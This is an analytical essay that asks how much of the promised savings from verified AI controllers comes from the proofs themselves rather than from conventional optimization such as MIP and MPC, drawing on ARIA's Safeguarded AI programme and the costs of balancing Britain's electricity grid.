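# What verified AI adds to conventional optimization and control

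## The claim, the controllers compared and how to divide a saving

Verified AI is software that has learned from data or simulation how to run a system, such as an electricity grid or a warehouse, and that comes with a mathematical proof about its behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a general route to safe AI, arguing that tests alone cannot give enough assurance about dangerous systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to build such software. *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), by the programme's director, Ammann, puts the benefits in fields like grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design at "hundreds of millions of pounds annually". If that is right, controllers with safety proofs would pay for themselves, and operators would want them for the financial benefit alone.

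But operators can already buy software that plans well and saves money without a proof about a neural network. So how much of the promised saving comes from the proof, and how much from better planning?

### One town, run four ways

A hypothetical small town off the main grid has a diesel generator and a battery. The generator costs £300 for every hour it runs, plus £100 for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it produces. Whenever it is on, it produces between 2 and 5 megawatts (MW), or 2 to 5 MWh in an hour. The battery holds 3 MWh, starts empty and, for simplicity, loses no energy. The town will use 2, 3 and 1 MWh over the next three hours. An operator who follows demand runs the generator in all three hours, at 2, 3 and 2 MW, which costs £1,600 and leaves 1 MWh in the battery.

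Mixed-integer programming (MIP) finds the cheapest plan when some choices are yes-or-no and the rest are quantities, under stated constraints. The yes-or-no choice here is whether the generator runs. As *Accounting for Optimal Control in the Sizing of Isolated Hybrid Renewable Energy* (2026) explains for systems much like this town, a generator with a minimum output needs an on/off variable, and that variable is what makes the problem mixed-integer. Write uₜ for on (1) or off (0) in hour t, pₜ for the generator's output, dₜ for demand and bₜ for the charge in the battery at the end of the hour. The task is to minimise the sum of 300uₜ + 100pₜ over the three hours, subject to

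bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + pₜ − dₜ

0 ≤ bₜ ≤ 3

2uₜ ≤ pₜ ≤ 5uₜ

The cheapest plan costs £1,200. It runs the generator at 3 MW for two hours and uses the battery to supply the town in the third hour. A reader can check that this is the lowest possible cost without searching through the alternatives. The town uses 6 MWh and the battery starts empty, so fuel costs at least £600. The generator produces at most 5 MWh in an hour, so it must run for at least two hours, which costs another £600.

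That short argument is a certificate, meaning data produced with a result that lets a simple program check that the result is right. It also shows that the optimality gap, the proved maximum distance between the cost of a plan and the lowest possible cost in the model, is zero. On large problems the check takes far more work because it must cover every branch of the solver's search. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) describes how a solver can record each bound it derives and the reason for it, so that a small separate program can check them all. Such checks are useful because, according to *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024), even leading solvers sometimes wrongly report that a plan is optimal or that no plan exists. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) adds an exact mode and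 checkable proof files to a free, widely applicable solver. Almost all other solvers use rounded arithmetic and cannot produce such files.

Conventional optimization can also provide proofs. Given a model, a forecast and some computing time, a MIP solver returns a plan with a proven bound on how far it is from optimal. The proof covers only that plan under that forecast, which may be wrong.

Suppose demand in the second hour is 4 MWh instead of 3. An operator who sticks to the plan leaves the generator at 3 MW, drains the battery and has to run the generator again in the third hour, for a total of £1,700. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the system to optimize a plan over a short future horizon, carries out the first step and then plans again. At the start of the second hour it uses the new figure, raises the generator to 4 MW and keeps the stored 1 MWh for the third hour, which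 brings the total to £1,300. MPC and MIP are often the same software. *Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* (2026) notes that MPC for small grids often solves a mixed-integer problem at each step, for the reason given in the town example.

MPC needs a model accurate enough to predict with and a solver fast enough to output each action in time. It can guarantee that constraints hold only in relation to a particular model (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), and even that takes careful design. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists "persistent feasibility" among the main concerns, meaning that a valid plan must exist at every step. If the controller plans to end each three-hour window with an empty battery and demand then jumps to 6 MW, the 5 MW generator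 cannot meet it and no valid plan exists.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. For the town, a neural network would control the generator over thousands of simulated days, with a reward that falls as fuel costs rise and a heavy penalty for each blackout. Training takes many trials but does not need a model that an optimizer can use. It produces a policy, which is a function that takes in the battery's charge, the hour and the demand and returns a generator setting almost at once. RL by itself does not guarantee that the policy will stay within limits, because penalties only discourage violations on average. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, points out that penalties give no hard guarantee at each decision. Training could well produce a policy that blacks out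 the town one night in a thousand because the diesel it saves on the other nights outweighs the penalty.

RL does not reliably save more than MPC either. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (Hussain, Samar and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 200 kWh battery at a commercial site in Portugal, using the site's demand and solar output for all of 2023. A MIP that received the true figures in advance cut the yearly bill by 24.6%, or €7,734. A simple planner that assumed each day would repeat the one before saved €7,675, or 99.2% as much. With the RL controller, the bill was €1,284 higher than with no battery at all. This RL controller was weak, though, with no forecasts among its inputs and only one year of training data. The planner was also limited, because it planned once a day and never revised the plan. I would not judge RL in general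 by this result.

In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) ran eight RL algorithms with built-in safety constraints on planning tasks for which an ordinary solver could compute the true optimum. On a five-generator version of the town's on/off problem, at least one algorithm came within 35% of the optimum while keeping violations low, but none did on a fuel-blending task and two plant-scheduling tasks. A 35% gap would be large for a grid operator, given that the solver had already found the best plan.

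Engineers can add a filter to a learned controller to block unsafe actions. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) used a filter that simulates each action the neural network proposes and blocks the unsafe ones. Without the filter, the learned policies were brittle under stress, while methods built for safety alone were too cautious. Such a filter helps, but the controller remains unverified unless someone proves that the filter blocks every unsafe action.

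### What a proof rests on

A verified controller has a checked proof that it meets a specification in a stated mathematical model of its surroundings, called the world model. The specification is the formal statement of what must hold, for example that voltage stays within limits with a given probability.

Suppose the town's world model makes three assumptions: demand never exceeds 6 MW, an hour above 5 MW is always followed by an hour of at most 4 MW, and the generator never fails. The specification is that the town never runs short. Any controller meets it if it starts with 1 MWh in the battery, draws on that reserve only in an hour above 5 MW, and refills it in the next hour. When demand is at most 5 MW, the generator can supply the town alone. In an hour above 5 MW, the generator supplies 5 MW and the battery supplies the rest, which is at most 1 MWh. In the next hour the generator has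 at least 1 MW to spare, so it can refill the reserve before another peak.

The proof works for a person, an MPC controller or a neural network, provided that the rule holds in every situation the world model allows. Ensuring this is the hard part for a neural network. Engineers must either prove it about the network itself or attach a verified override. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis of the ARIA programme, proposes using powerful AI to search for such proofs and a simple program to check the certificates, so that nobody needs to trust the AI that found them.

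The proof does not make its assumptions true, so the quality of the world model matters as much as the proof. If two peak hours come in a row on a hot evening, the lights go out even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues accept this and offer a simple way to estimate the risk. If the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a specification proved over n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that minimum is only about 42% if ε is one in ten thousand per hour, and about 99% if ε is one in a million.

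The specification can also miss what the operator cares about. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to make wind turbines support the frequency of a small diesel-and-wind grid when a sudden load pulls it down. The paper proves stability for a simplified linear model with four variables by showing that a quantity computed from the grid's state, a little like the energy of a swinging pendulum, shrinks at every step until the disturbance has died away. In a detailed simulation, a sudden load of 0.75 MW pulled the frequency down to about 59.35 Hz without the network and to about 59.5 Hz, the lower safety limit, with it.

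The proof did not cover staying above the limit, however, and in some runs on the simplified model the frequency dipped slightly below it. Kamal and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit to allow for such errors, but this adds a safety margin, which a guarantee might have made smaller. The stability condition was still useful. A simpler controller that they trained without one kept the first dip within the limit, but the frequency then began to swing out of control.

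### Dividing the saving

The comparison has four rungs. The yearly costs below are made up, and the unit could be a million pounds.

| Rung | In the town | Yearly cost | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | The generator follows demand | 100 | Experience |
| Conventional baseline | MPC that solves a MIP at each step | 92 | Proved gaps and constraints, if model and forecast are right |
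| Unverified controller | A neural network trained by RL, perhaps with a fence | 89 | Test results |
| Verified controller | A neural network with a checked proof | 90 | A proof relative to a world model and a specification |

The conventional baseline is the best MIP, MPC or established heuristic that the operator could install today, which may be better than what it now uses. The headline saving is the gain of the new controller over current practice, here 100 − 90 = 10. The guarantee's share is the part of that saving that would vanish if the proof were gone and the operator used the best permitted alternative:

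guarantee's share = cost of the cheapest permitted option without the proof − cost of the verified controller

Where the rules bar unverified AI, the cheapest alternative to verified AI is the conventional baseline, which costs 92, so the guarantee is worth 92 − 90 = 2. The other 8 of the headline saving of 10 come from better planning, which the operator could have had without verified AI. Where the rules allow unverified AI, the cheapest alternative costs 89, so the guarantee is worth 89 − 90 = −1, before counting any accidents it prevents. The machine, the town and the headline saving are the same in both cases, so the guarantee's value differs only because the rules do.

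A saving measured against current practice therefore shows little about what the proofs contribute. A seller of verified AI can truthfully report a saving of 10, even though MPC alone would have saved 8. The guarantee's share also depends on how good the MPC baseline is. If the operator's engineers had tuned their MPC down to a cost of 90, that share would be zero, even with unverified AI barred.

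For the Portuguese battery, Hussain and colleagues' planner came within €58 a year of the perfect-foresight benchmark, so in their model a better controller, verified or not, could have added only about that much. The case was easy because electricity prices were fixed in advance. More complex systems may leave more room for improvement.

### How a proof can earn money, and what it costs

The 2 in the example comes from *permission to automate*. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, a project on controlling large numbers of small devices at the edge of the grid, says that the lack of safety guarantees has kept system operators from adopting learned controllers. Ammann likewise counts useful applications that go unused because people don't trust them as a loss. Both are part of the ARIA programme and have an interest in this diagnosis, but it is plausible. This source of value depends on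 whether a proof is the only thing that would get automation permitted. If a regulator would accept a long test record and a fence, the unverified controller becomes a permitted alternative and verification no longer adds this value.

A proof may also allow *smaller safety margins*, the capacity or distance from a limit that operators hold back because they are unsure what will happen. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, argues that grid operators keep extra plants running because they lack a detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout. In the town, a cautious operator might keep 2 MWh in reserve. If a proof shows that 1 MWh is enough, a third of the battery becomes available for cutting costs. However, the proof might instead show that the reserve is too small, which would raise costs. And once engineers know that 1 MWh suffices, they can write bₜ ≥ 1 into the ordinary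 MPC for normal hours, so some of the saving does not depend on verified *AI*.

*Fewer accidents* can offset the −1. If a blackout costs the town 50, a proof that cuts the yearly chance of one by 2 percentage points saves 1 a year on average, and the verified controller breaks even with the unverified one. For rare and very costly accidents, this term could outweigh everything else in the sum. It is also the hardest term to measure, because an unsafe controller can run for a few years without an accident by luck.

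The last source is *less human supervision*. Ammann hopes that AI can work in areas that now need a person to oversee every step. The saving is unlikely to be the whole wage bill, since Dalrymple's scheme has operators continuously monitor whether the real surroundings still match the world model. It can also overlap with the saving from permission to automate. If the law allows a learned controller only when a person supervises it, removing the supervisor and gaining permission to automate produce the same saving, and an estimate should count it once.

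The first drawback of verification is lost performance, because a verified controller must avoid actions that might be fine but that nobody can prove safe. The gap between 89 and 90 represents that loss. Dalrymple's 2024 design also includes a backup controller that takes over when verification of the main one fails. The backup has stronger guarantees but performs worse, so the gap widens the more often the backup is used.

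Somebody also has to build the world model, agree the specification and revise both when the town buys a second generator. Agreeing a specification can be awkward even for room temperature. The studies in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* report comfort in different ways: as an effect of under 0.5 °C, as temperatures within 1.2 °C of the setting, and as a predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%. A proof needs one declared limit, and the operator must then measure violations in the same terms.

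Ammann concedes that the effort of proving has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, but is betting that AI tools will change this. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues add that developers could spread much of the cost over many systems, because specifications and methods of proof carry over from one to the next. The yearly cost of 90 leaves out modelling and proving. If the two together cost 20 and last ten years, they add 2 a year, which for one town is the guarantee's entire share of the saving. Spread over twenty towns, they add only 0.1 a year for each, provided that the towns are similar enough for one world model to fit them all.

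## The Safeguarded AI programme and the comparison it planned

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to test whether verified controllers could compete on performance as well as safety. Researchers would train a controller for a complex system, prove limits on its behaviour and compare it with alternatives that had no proof. ARIA cancelled that work in 2025, before choosing anyone to do it. The plan still matters here because the significance of a success would have depended on which alternatives the verified controller had to beat.

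### Billions in total, hundreds of millions a year

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis aimed for a demonstration in a setting where full deployment would have a net present value of billions of pounds. Ammann's May 2026 thesis puts the benefits at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The 2024 figure is a total over many years, so the smaller yearly figure does not imply a tenfold cut.

Money that arrives later is worth less today, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate r, a saving of S at the end of each of the next n years has a present value of

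S × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

At a 5% discount rate, saving £200m a year for 20 years is worth about £2.5bn today. If deployment takes ten years and the 20 years of savings start only then, the value falls to £1.5bn. If the savings start at once but last only five years, because ordinary software then catches up, it is about £870m. A *net* present value also subtracts the cost of building and running the system. Both figures could therefore describe the same project, but converting one into the other requires a start date, a duration, a discount rate and the costs.

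Dalrymple used both. His criteria for choosing applications included benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. ARIA's August 2024 call for application teams replaced this with a total value of billions, and Ammann later went back to the yearly figure. The number in the 2026 thesis therefore repeats an earlier target rather than lowering it.

Neither figure shows how much of the savings would come from the guarantee. Dalrymple's yearly criterion concerned what society could gain "if humanity mastered automated control" of the whole problem, and an MPC controller that achieved such control would bring the same gain. ARIA used these total savings mainly to decide which fields were big enough to pursue.

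### From world model to backup controller

The work would have started with the world model, a mathematical description of the system. AI assistants would help engineers build it from spreadsheets, technical drawings and scientific papers, and people would then audit it. For the small town with a diesel generator and a battery, the model would include how often demand jumps and how often the generator fails. The engineers would also write a specification, such as "if the battery holds at least 1 MWh at 6 pm, the chance of a blackout before midnight is at most 0.1%".

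A much more capable AI would then produce the controller and the proof. ARIA's April 2025 call for a machine-learning team describes this AI as too unsafe to deploy directly, so it would work inside a secure box and only its checked outputs would leave. The AI would train a neural network by a form of reinforcement learning. Whenever the verifier found a situation in which the network broke the specification, that situation could be added to the training data.

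One way to prove the town's 0.1% limit is to give every possible state of the town a score. The score must never be negative, must be at least 1 in any blackout, and must not rise on average from one hour to the next while the controller is in charge. The chance of a blackout then cannot exceed the starting score, so a score of 0.001 at 6 pm proves the limit. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. Finding one for a neural network may take a huge search, but Ammann expects certificates of this kind to take far less computation to check than to find.

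Dalrymple later widened the plan to include weaker methods, whose estimates are guaranteed only to approach the right answer as computing time grows. A controller backed only by such an estimate would not be verified in the sense used here.

Ammann describes certifying the main controller, its monitor and the backup that can take over as one system. This matters for any comparison, because if the monitor and backup keep the town safe whatever the main controller does, the main controller could be ordinary MPC instead of a neural network.

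### What the verified controller had to beat

Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning team to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller for a complex and important system. The controller would come with proven bounds on the probability of harm, and it would perform better and cope better with adverse events than "non-certified baselines". Other teams would then take the technology to customers. ARIA's stretch goal was for an operator to be using it in practice by 2028.

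The August 2024 call framed the economic question well. It set out to challenge the claim that guaranteed safe AI adds no economic value beyond mainstream AI, which is close to asking whether the guarantee's share is zero. But it asked for an improvement over existing operations, a test the town's verified controller would have passed easily even though MPC alone could have brought most of its saving.

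The "non-certified baselines" in the April 2025 call could have included MPC, and a demanding team might have chosen it, but the call's only example is "LLM agent loops", in which a language model repeatedly picks an action, sees the result and picks the next. That is a reasonable baseline for Dalrymple's wider argument about whether AI developers and states could give up mainstream AI without losing too much of its value. But an operator who already owns a good solver would learn very little from seeing verified AI run a generator better than an LLM agent loop.

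ARIA's June 2025 call for the £18m award was more careful about measuring progress. Applicants had to propose measures of progress in world modelling, reasoning, safety verification and training controllers, and give a baseline for each using off-the-shelf tools. They also had to predict how much those measures would improve through general progress in AI. This would have helped separate the programme's contribution from progress that would have happened anyway. Requiring similar baselines for an operator's costs would have meant comparing against mixed-integer programming and model predictive control.

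### Which applications qualified

Two of Dalrymple's seven criteria for an early application matter most here. One was a need for high trust, meaning that insufficient reliability is a serious barrier to automation and the programme's methods could address it directly. This criterion selects fields where a proof is most likely to earn money by getting automation permitted. That makes sense for a first demonstration, but a good result there would not carry over to fields whose operators already accept unverified AI. Even in the selected fields, if an operator is holding back because of old equipment or unclear liability, a proof may not change its mind.

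The other criterion was an existing baseline controller. It had to handle large cases already, if only approximately or at high cost, so that the new system's headline saving could be measured against it. The baseline did not have to be good, so the town's habit of letting the generator follow demand would meet the criterion.

A suitable system also had to be well understood, measurable and predictable, because otherwise nobody could write a trustworthy world model of it. Dalrymple wanted problems that were hard because they had many components or, less ideally, because they took too long to compute. But MIP and MPC also rely on models, so these criteria steered the programme towards problems where conventional optimization should be strong. Leaving conventional optimization out of the comparison would therefore have mattered more for these problems than for almost any others.

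The scalability requirement could have helped with this comparison. Each application needed a range of problems, from nearly trivial ones, through some that existing methods solve routinely, to one so large that solving it would be a major advance. A MIP solver could find the true optimum for the smaller problems. For the larger ones, its optimality gap would at least limit how much more any other method could save in the model. If the verified network did better only on problems where the solver ran out of time, the likely reason would be the network's speed rather than its proof.

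### The missing arms

To separate the effect of the proof from that of the optimizer, an experiment has to vary them independently. The table does this for the town, where current practice costs 100 a year. The 91 is a new made-up figure for the yearly cost of MPC when a proof that a smaller reserve is enough allows it to hold less.

| Main controller | Yearly cost without a proof | Yearly cost with a proof |
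|---|---|---|
| MPC that solves a MIP at each step | 92 | 91 |
| Neural network trained by RL | 89 | 90 |

Where the rules bar unverified AI, the guarantee's share is still 2. But verified MPC provides 1 of that 2, so only the other 1 depends on verified AI. A trial that used current practice as its only comparison would not separate these contributions.

All four controllers would need the same forecasts and a fair allowance of computing time and engineers' effort. The unverified network should also be trained without the constraints used to make a network verifiable. If researchers instead used the verified network without its certificate, the two would perform identically, and the comparison would miss any performance lost by training for verifiability.

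The simulator should also differ from the world model, because the proof already bounds how often the specification can fail inside that model. A useful test of resilience would include events that the model leaves out, such as two peak hours in a row or a broken generator. In these events, an MPC controller that replans quickly might do better than a neural network whose proof is valid but doesn't cover them.

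Simulation could also show how much evidence a test record provides. To establish with 95% confidence that a controller blacks out the town on fewer than one day in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 independent days without a blackout. A computer can simulate those days quickly, but observing them in the real town would take 82 years. This is a strong argument for a proof when the acceptable risk is tiny, provided that the world model is accurate enough, as it must also be for simulated tests.

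Researchers would have to ask operators and regulators which of the four they would permit, with how much supervision and on what evidence, because no simulation can show whether a regulator would let the controller run. ARIA's first-phase application teams were well placed to ask, since ARIA was paying them to study what customers needed.

The plan neither ruled out nor required these arms, so a team could have met its stated goals without learning how much the proof added.

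### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November, explains why the agency stopped the £18m machine-learning award. Frontier models had repeatedly turned out more capable than he had expected. He now thought many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon arrive without it, and that he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, he agreed. Under Ammann's thesis, the £18m goes instead to the programme's open-source toolkit for writing models and specifications and checking proofs.

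ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications in physical systems, for which it had planned to give two to four teams a little over £8m. On the programme's page in mid-2026, ARIA gave a different reason for this decision. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. Such a demonstration was more useful while developers might still keep high-risk models off the open market, but ARIA concluded that events had disproved this hypothesis. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement to use AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

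These reasons are unrelated to whether a verified controller saves money, so the cancellation is not evidence against the economic claim, though it did remove the planned test. Dalrymple's reason suggests that proofs will become easier to produce, since general models will get better at finding them. But the same models will help engineers write better MPC software and train better unverified controllers, so progress in AI could raise or lower the guarantee's share.

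### What the first-phase teams produced

Nine teams took part in the first phase of applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish and considered extending a few of the projects. Their task was to learn what customers needed and build test problems, models and ways of evaluating controllers. They were not expected to produce a finished verified controller, so the lack of one should not count against them.

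One Oxford project, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, applies verification to AI in business processes. It uses PRISM, which calculates probabilities in models of partly random systems. Suppose an AI tool approves 90% of a company's invoices by itself and gets 1% of those wrong, and staff later catch half of the errors. The chance that a given invoice is wrongly approved and not caught is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.45%. PRISM can calculate such probabilities for processes with many steps, loops and choices.

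The team announced that it would analyse automated systems in this way and evaluate them against safety benchmarks. A company could learn from this whether the tool makes too many mistakes to run alone, which is relevant to permission to automate. To learn whether a conventional scheduler or a simple set of rules would have saved as much, the company would also need a cost comparison.

The energy and logistics teams have published more. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists a method for coordinating household devices among its output. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) tests this method on 1,000 simulated controllers. The benchmarks it names are other learning methods, not MIP or MPC. HASH, the start-up leading the logistics work, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and is running pilots with companies. Its chief executive, Vilkinsons (2026), describes the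 pilots and their software but gives no measured saving over any baseline.

### The turn to cybersecurity

In August 2024 ARIA left verified software out of its applications call because it thought AI researchers already saw such software as possible and valuable. Two years later, verified software is the programme's main application. Ammann argues that AI's growing ability to attack computer systems has made the need for it urgent. There is good evidence that proofs can help. In an earlier programme, HACMS, the American defence research agency DARPA used formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system). These withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

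Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems used to communicate over dedicated wires, but their connections now often cross the internet. He also expects quicker feedback from information technology than from physical infrastructure, which matters if AI is about to change society fast. Both are sensible reasons for a programme that ends in 2027 to start there.

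The first cybersecurity call ran from 18 May to 1 July 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call, *ARIA*, lists £2.5m to £3.5m for each team building verified software and £2m to £3m for a team attacking it. ARIA has since opened a £20m rolling call for three to six teams of builders, working in eight-week cycles. According to the programme's page, which already advertises the rolling call, ARIA will announce the winners of the first call in the coming months.

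Cybersecurity may provide a cleaner measure of a proof's value. A firewall does not schedule diesel use, so better planning cannot account for the benefit. ARIA could pay one team to build a component with proofs and another to build the same component with ordinary tests, using the same AI tools and budget, and then have the same attackers target both. The difference in successful attacks would nearly isolate the proof's contribution to safety.

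But that result would not transfer easily to a power grid. According to ARIA's 2024 call, verified software hardly needs a separate world model, because the specification already contains most of it. A proof about a grid controller, however, depends on assumptions about weather, demand and equipment failures. Building a secure firewall would also not show whether a proof would let an operator hold less reserve, or whether the saving would exceed what MPC already offers.

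Ammann's thesis still lists energy, transport and supply chains as later targets, and she asks whether faster progress would justify another applications call in 2027. Some of the underlying mathematical work also continues. ARIA's August 2026 list has 15 active theory projects, including one on supermartingale certificates. But the programme is due to end in December 2027, so a team funded by such a call would have less than a year to build a controller and test it on a real system, which is too short to test it in all four seasons.

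## Balancing Britain's electricity grid

Dalrymple argued in June 2025 that grid operators hold too much in reserve because they cannot see how close they are to a blackout. He put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at over £3bn a year. AI could track the grid closely enough to let operators hold less in reserve. In his view, the main obstacle to using AI in the control room is a lack of safety guarantees, since AI models are already improving fast.

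The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances the grid for England, Scotland and Wales. Its *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) gives the cost of balancing as £3,093m for the year to March 2026. The cost was £2.7bn the year before, according to pv magazine. In 2024 ARIA used a figure of £7bn for 2022/23, which is more than twice either of these and would be a poor basis for estimating savings today.

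Most of the money pays for the consequences of some places having more electricity than the network can carry away, but Dalrymple's argument also depends on a large part of it paying for caution.

### What balancing pays for

Generators and suppliers trade electricity among themselves until an hour before delivery. NESO then pays some plants to produce more and others to produce less, mostly through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. NESO's *Balancing costs* gives two main reasons for this. Supply has to match demand every second, or the grid's frequency drifts away from 50 Hz, and the flow on each part of the network has to stay within physical limits.

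The second reason, which costs far more, is that a power line overheats if it carries too much current. Engineers call this limit a thermal constraint. On a windy day, Scotland produces more electricity than the lines to England can carry, so NESO pays Scottish wind farms to switch off and pays other plants, often gas, to replace them south of the bottleneck. At the average prices of March 2026, NESO paid about £8 for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it turned down and £145 for each one it turned up, so moving 1,000 MWh of production past a bottleneck cost about £153,000.

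NESO also has to keep voltage within limits. Large power stations do this by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so the power station has to be near where it is needed. NESO spends most of its voltage-control money in south-west England, where it pays gas plants to run when demand is too low for them to run anyway.

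The heavy rotors of such plants also provide inertia, which slows any change in frequency. If a power station fails, inertia allows time for frequency response, in which batteries and plants react automatically within seconds. Reserve, spare capacity that NESO can call on within minutes, then takes over.

NESO forecasts each of these costs. The table draws on its *BSUoS Forecast for Jul-26* (2026) and *BSUoS Forecast for Sep-26* (2026). BSUoS is the charge that passes balancing costs on to electricity users.

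| Item | What NESO buys | June 2026 (£m) | August 2026 to January 2027 (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Changes in output that keep the network within its limits | 192 | 1,480 |
| Frequency control | Automatic response within seconds | 30 | 203 |
| Reserve | Spare capacity, upwards or downwards | 11 | 75 |
| Energy imbalance | Power to close the gap that the market has left | 10 | 59 |
| Restoration | The ability to restart the grid after a blackout | 3 | 37 |
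| Other | Smaller services | 19 | 130 |
| Total | | 265 | 1,984 |

Constraints make up about three-quarters of both totals. Thermal constraints alone cost £2.0bn in 2025/26, nearly two-thirds of that year's bill, according to *Grid lock* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026).

### The part a better controller could reach

Dalrymple's argument applies most directly to energy imbalance, reserve and frequency control. These cost £51m in the June forecast and £67m in the later one. If a better controller cut the June figure by 10%, which is only an assumption, it would save about £5m a month, or £60m a year. To save £200m a year from these items alone, it would have to cut the June figure by about a third.

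The forecast split between constraints and other balancing costs is not very reliable. Balancing cost £302m in June 2026. According to NESO's *BSUoS Outturn for Jun-26* (2026), constraints cost £37m less than forecast, while everything else cost £75m more, roughly double its forecast. NESO's *June 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026) divides the same £302m differently, into £225m for constraints and £77m for the rest. If everything outside constraints counts as controllable, controllable costs come to about £80m a month for April to July 2026, and a 10% cut would save almost £100m a year.

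The categories also overlap physically. When a bottleneck traps spare capacity in Scotland, NESO has to buy a replacement elsewhere, and its monthly reports count this as a constraint cost. *Britain's zombie exports cost £36m in four days* (Watts, 2026) describes an extreme case from late November, when NESO issued ten warnings of tight margins in four days. For every warning, the generation NESO had to exclude because of constraints exceeded the shortfall, usually by two to eight times. Watts concludes that Britain had enough power but too few wires to carry it. A controller that knew exactly how much reserve the country needed would still have had to find it on the right side of the bottleneck.

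### A margin that NESO narrowed by itself

By requiring less inertia, NESO has already made one large saving of the kind Dalrymple describes. Its *April 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026) lists £536m of savings for 2025/26, including £164m from this change.

The physics is simple enough to write down. If the grid loses P gigawatts of supply while its spinning machines store E gigawatt-seconds of energy, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

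50 × P / (2 × E) hertz per second

If a 1.2 GW power station fails when the grid has 150 gigawatt-seconds of inertia, the frequency starts to fall at 0.2 Hz per second. With 120 gigawatt-seconds, it starts to fall at 0.25 Hz per second, so the batteries have less time to respond. If they are still fast enough, the grid doesn't need the extra inertia, and NESO can stop paying gas plants to run just to provide it.

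NESO makes this decision through its Frequency Risk and Control Report, which weighs the cost of protection against the risk of frequency deviations of various sizes. The specification of a verified controller would contain something close to this. The saving came from a better analysis of risk, without a neural network or a proof about one, and is almost three times the £60m that a 10% cut in the controllable items would bring. The conventional baseline now includes this saving, so it can no longer be counted as a gain from verified AI.

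During 2025/26 the grid's frequency never deviated by more than 0.5 Hz for over a minute. That is reassuring, but one year without such a deviation is weak evidence about an event that should be very rare. A proof that covered combinations of failures missed by the risk analysis might show that NESO had cut inertia too far. In that case, the guarantee would raise the balancing bill but would be useful because it prevented blackouts.

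In June 2026 NESO widened a different margin by buying 200 to 400 MW more frequency response while it investigated a concern about system security, according to its weekly industry briefing, the *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026). This supports Dalrymple's diagnosis that uncertainty costs money. But NESO was unsure how the grid itself behaved. A proof about a controller would not have resolved that uncertainty, because the proof would have relied on a world model that contained it.

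### Too few cables, or limits that are too cautious?

A £60m estimate leaves out constraint costs, so it would understate the value of verified AI if a better controller could get more power through the existing lines. Even a modest improvement would matter, because each 1% off the £2.0bn thermal constraint bill would save £20m a year.

Most of the evidence suggests that high balancing costs come from a lack of transmission capacity. On 12 March 2026 balancing cost £24.8m, the most of any day in that financial year. Potential wind output was the highest of the month, and several Scottish lines were out of service. A week later, with little wind and no need to switch off wind farms, balancing cost £2.5m with the same control room and software. Costs also vary with the weather over longer periods. In NESO's benchmark formula for 2025/26, each extra terawatt-hour of wind in a month adds £23.5m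 to constraint costs.

The cost of grid constraints is growing as wind farms open faster than transmission lines. *Cost of switching off wind farms passes £1.5bn, topping 2025 total* (Young, 2026) reports Octopus Energy's estimate that wind constraints had cost £1.51bn by early October, including a record £404m in September. Anthony at GridteamAI notes that NESO expects thermal constraints to cost £3.9bn in 2027. One reason is that cables such as Eastern Green Link 1, which will run under the sea from Scotland to north-east England, are late. NESO needed the link in 2027, but the cable's owners fell behind schedule and asked the energy regulator, Ofgem, to excuse 480 days of delay.

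In its *Reformed National Pricing Delivery Plan*, the UK government attributes constraint costs to a backlog of under-investment and expects up to £70bn of transmission spending to help reduce them. NESO calls building more network the "most impactful" long-term remedy, pv magazine reports. NESO now estimates that the grid needs about £89bn of investment through the 2030s and that balancing costs could triple between 2031 and 2035 if the work is late, according to Enerdata's *UK must commit GBP89bn to modernize its power network, NESO reports* (2026). The work worsens constraints at first, because engineers have to switch off old lines to upgrade them. In its forecast for July 2026, NESO attributes lower limits on many of the network's main routes to this work.

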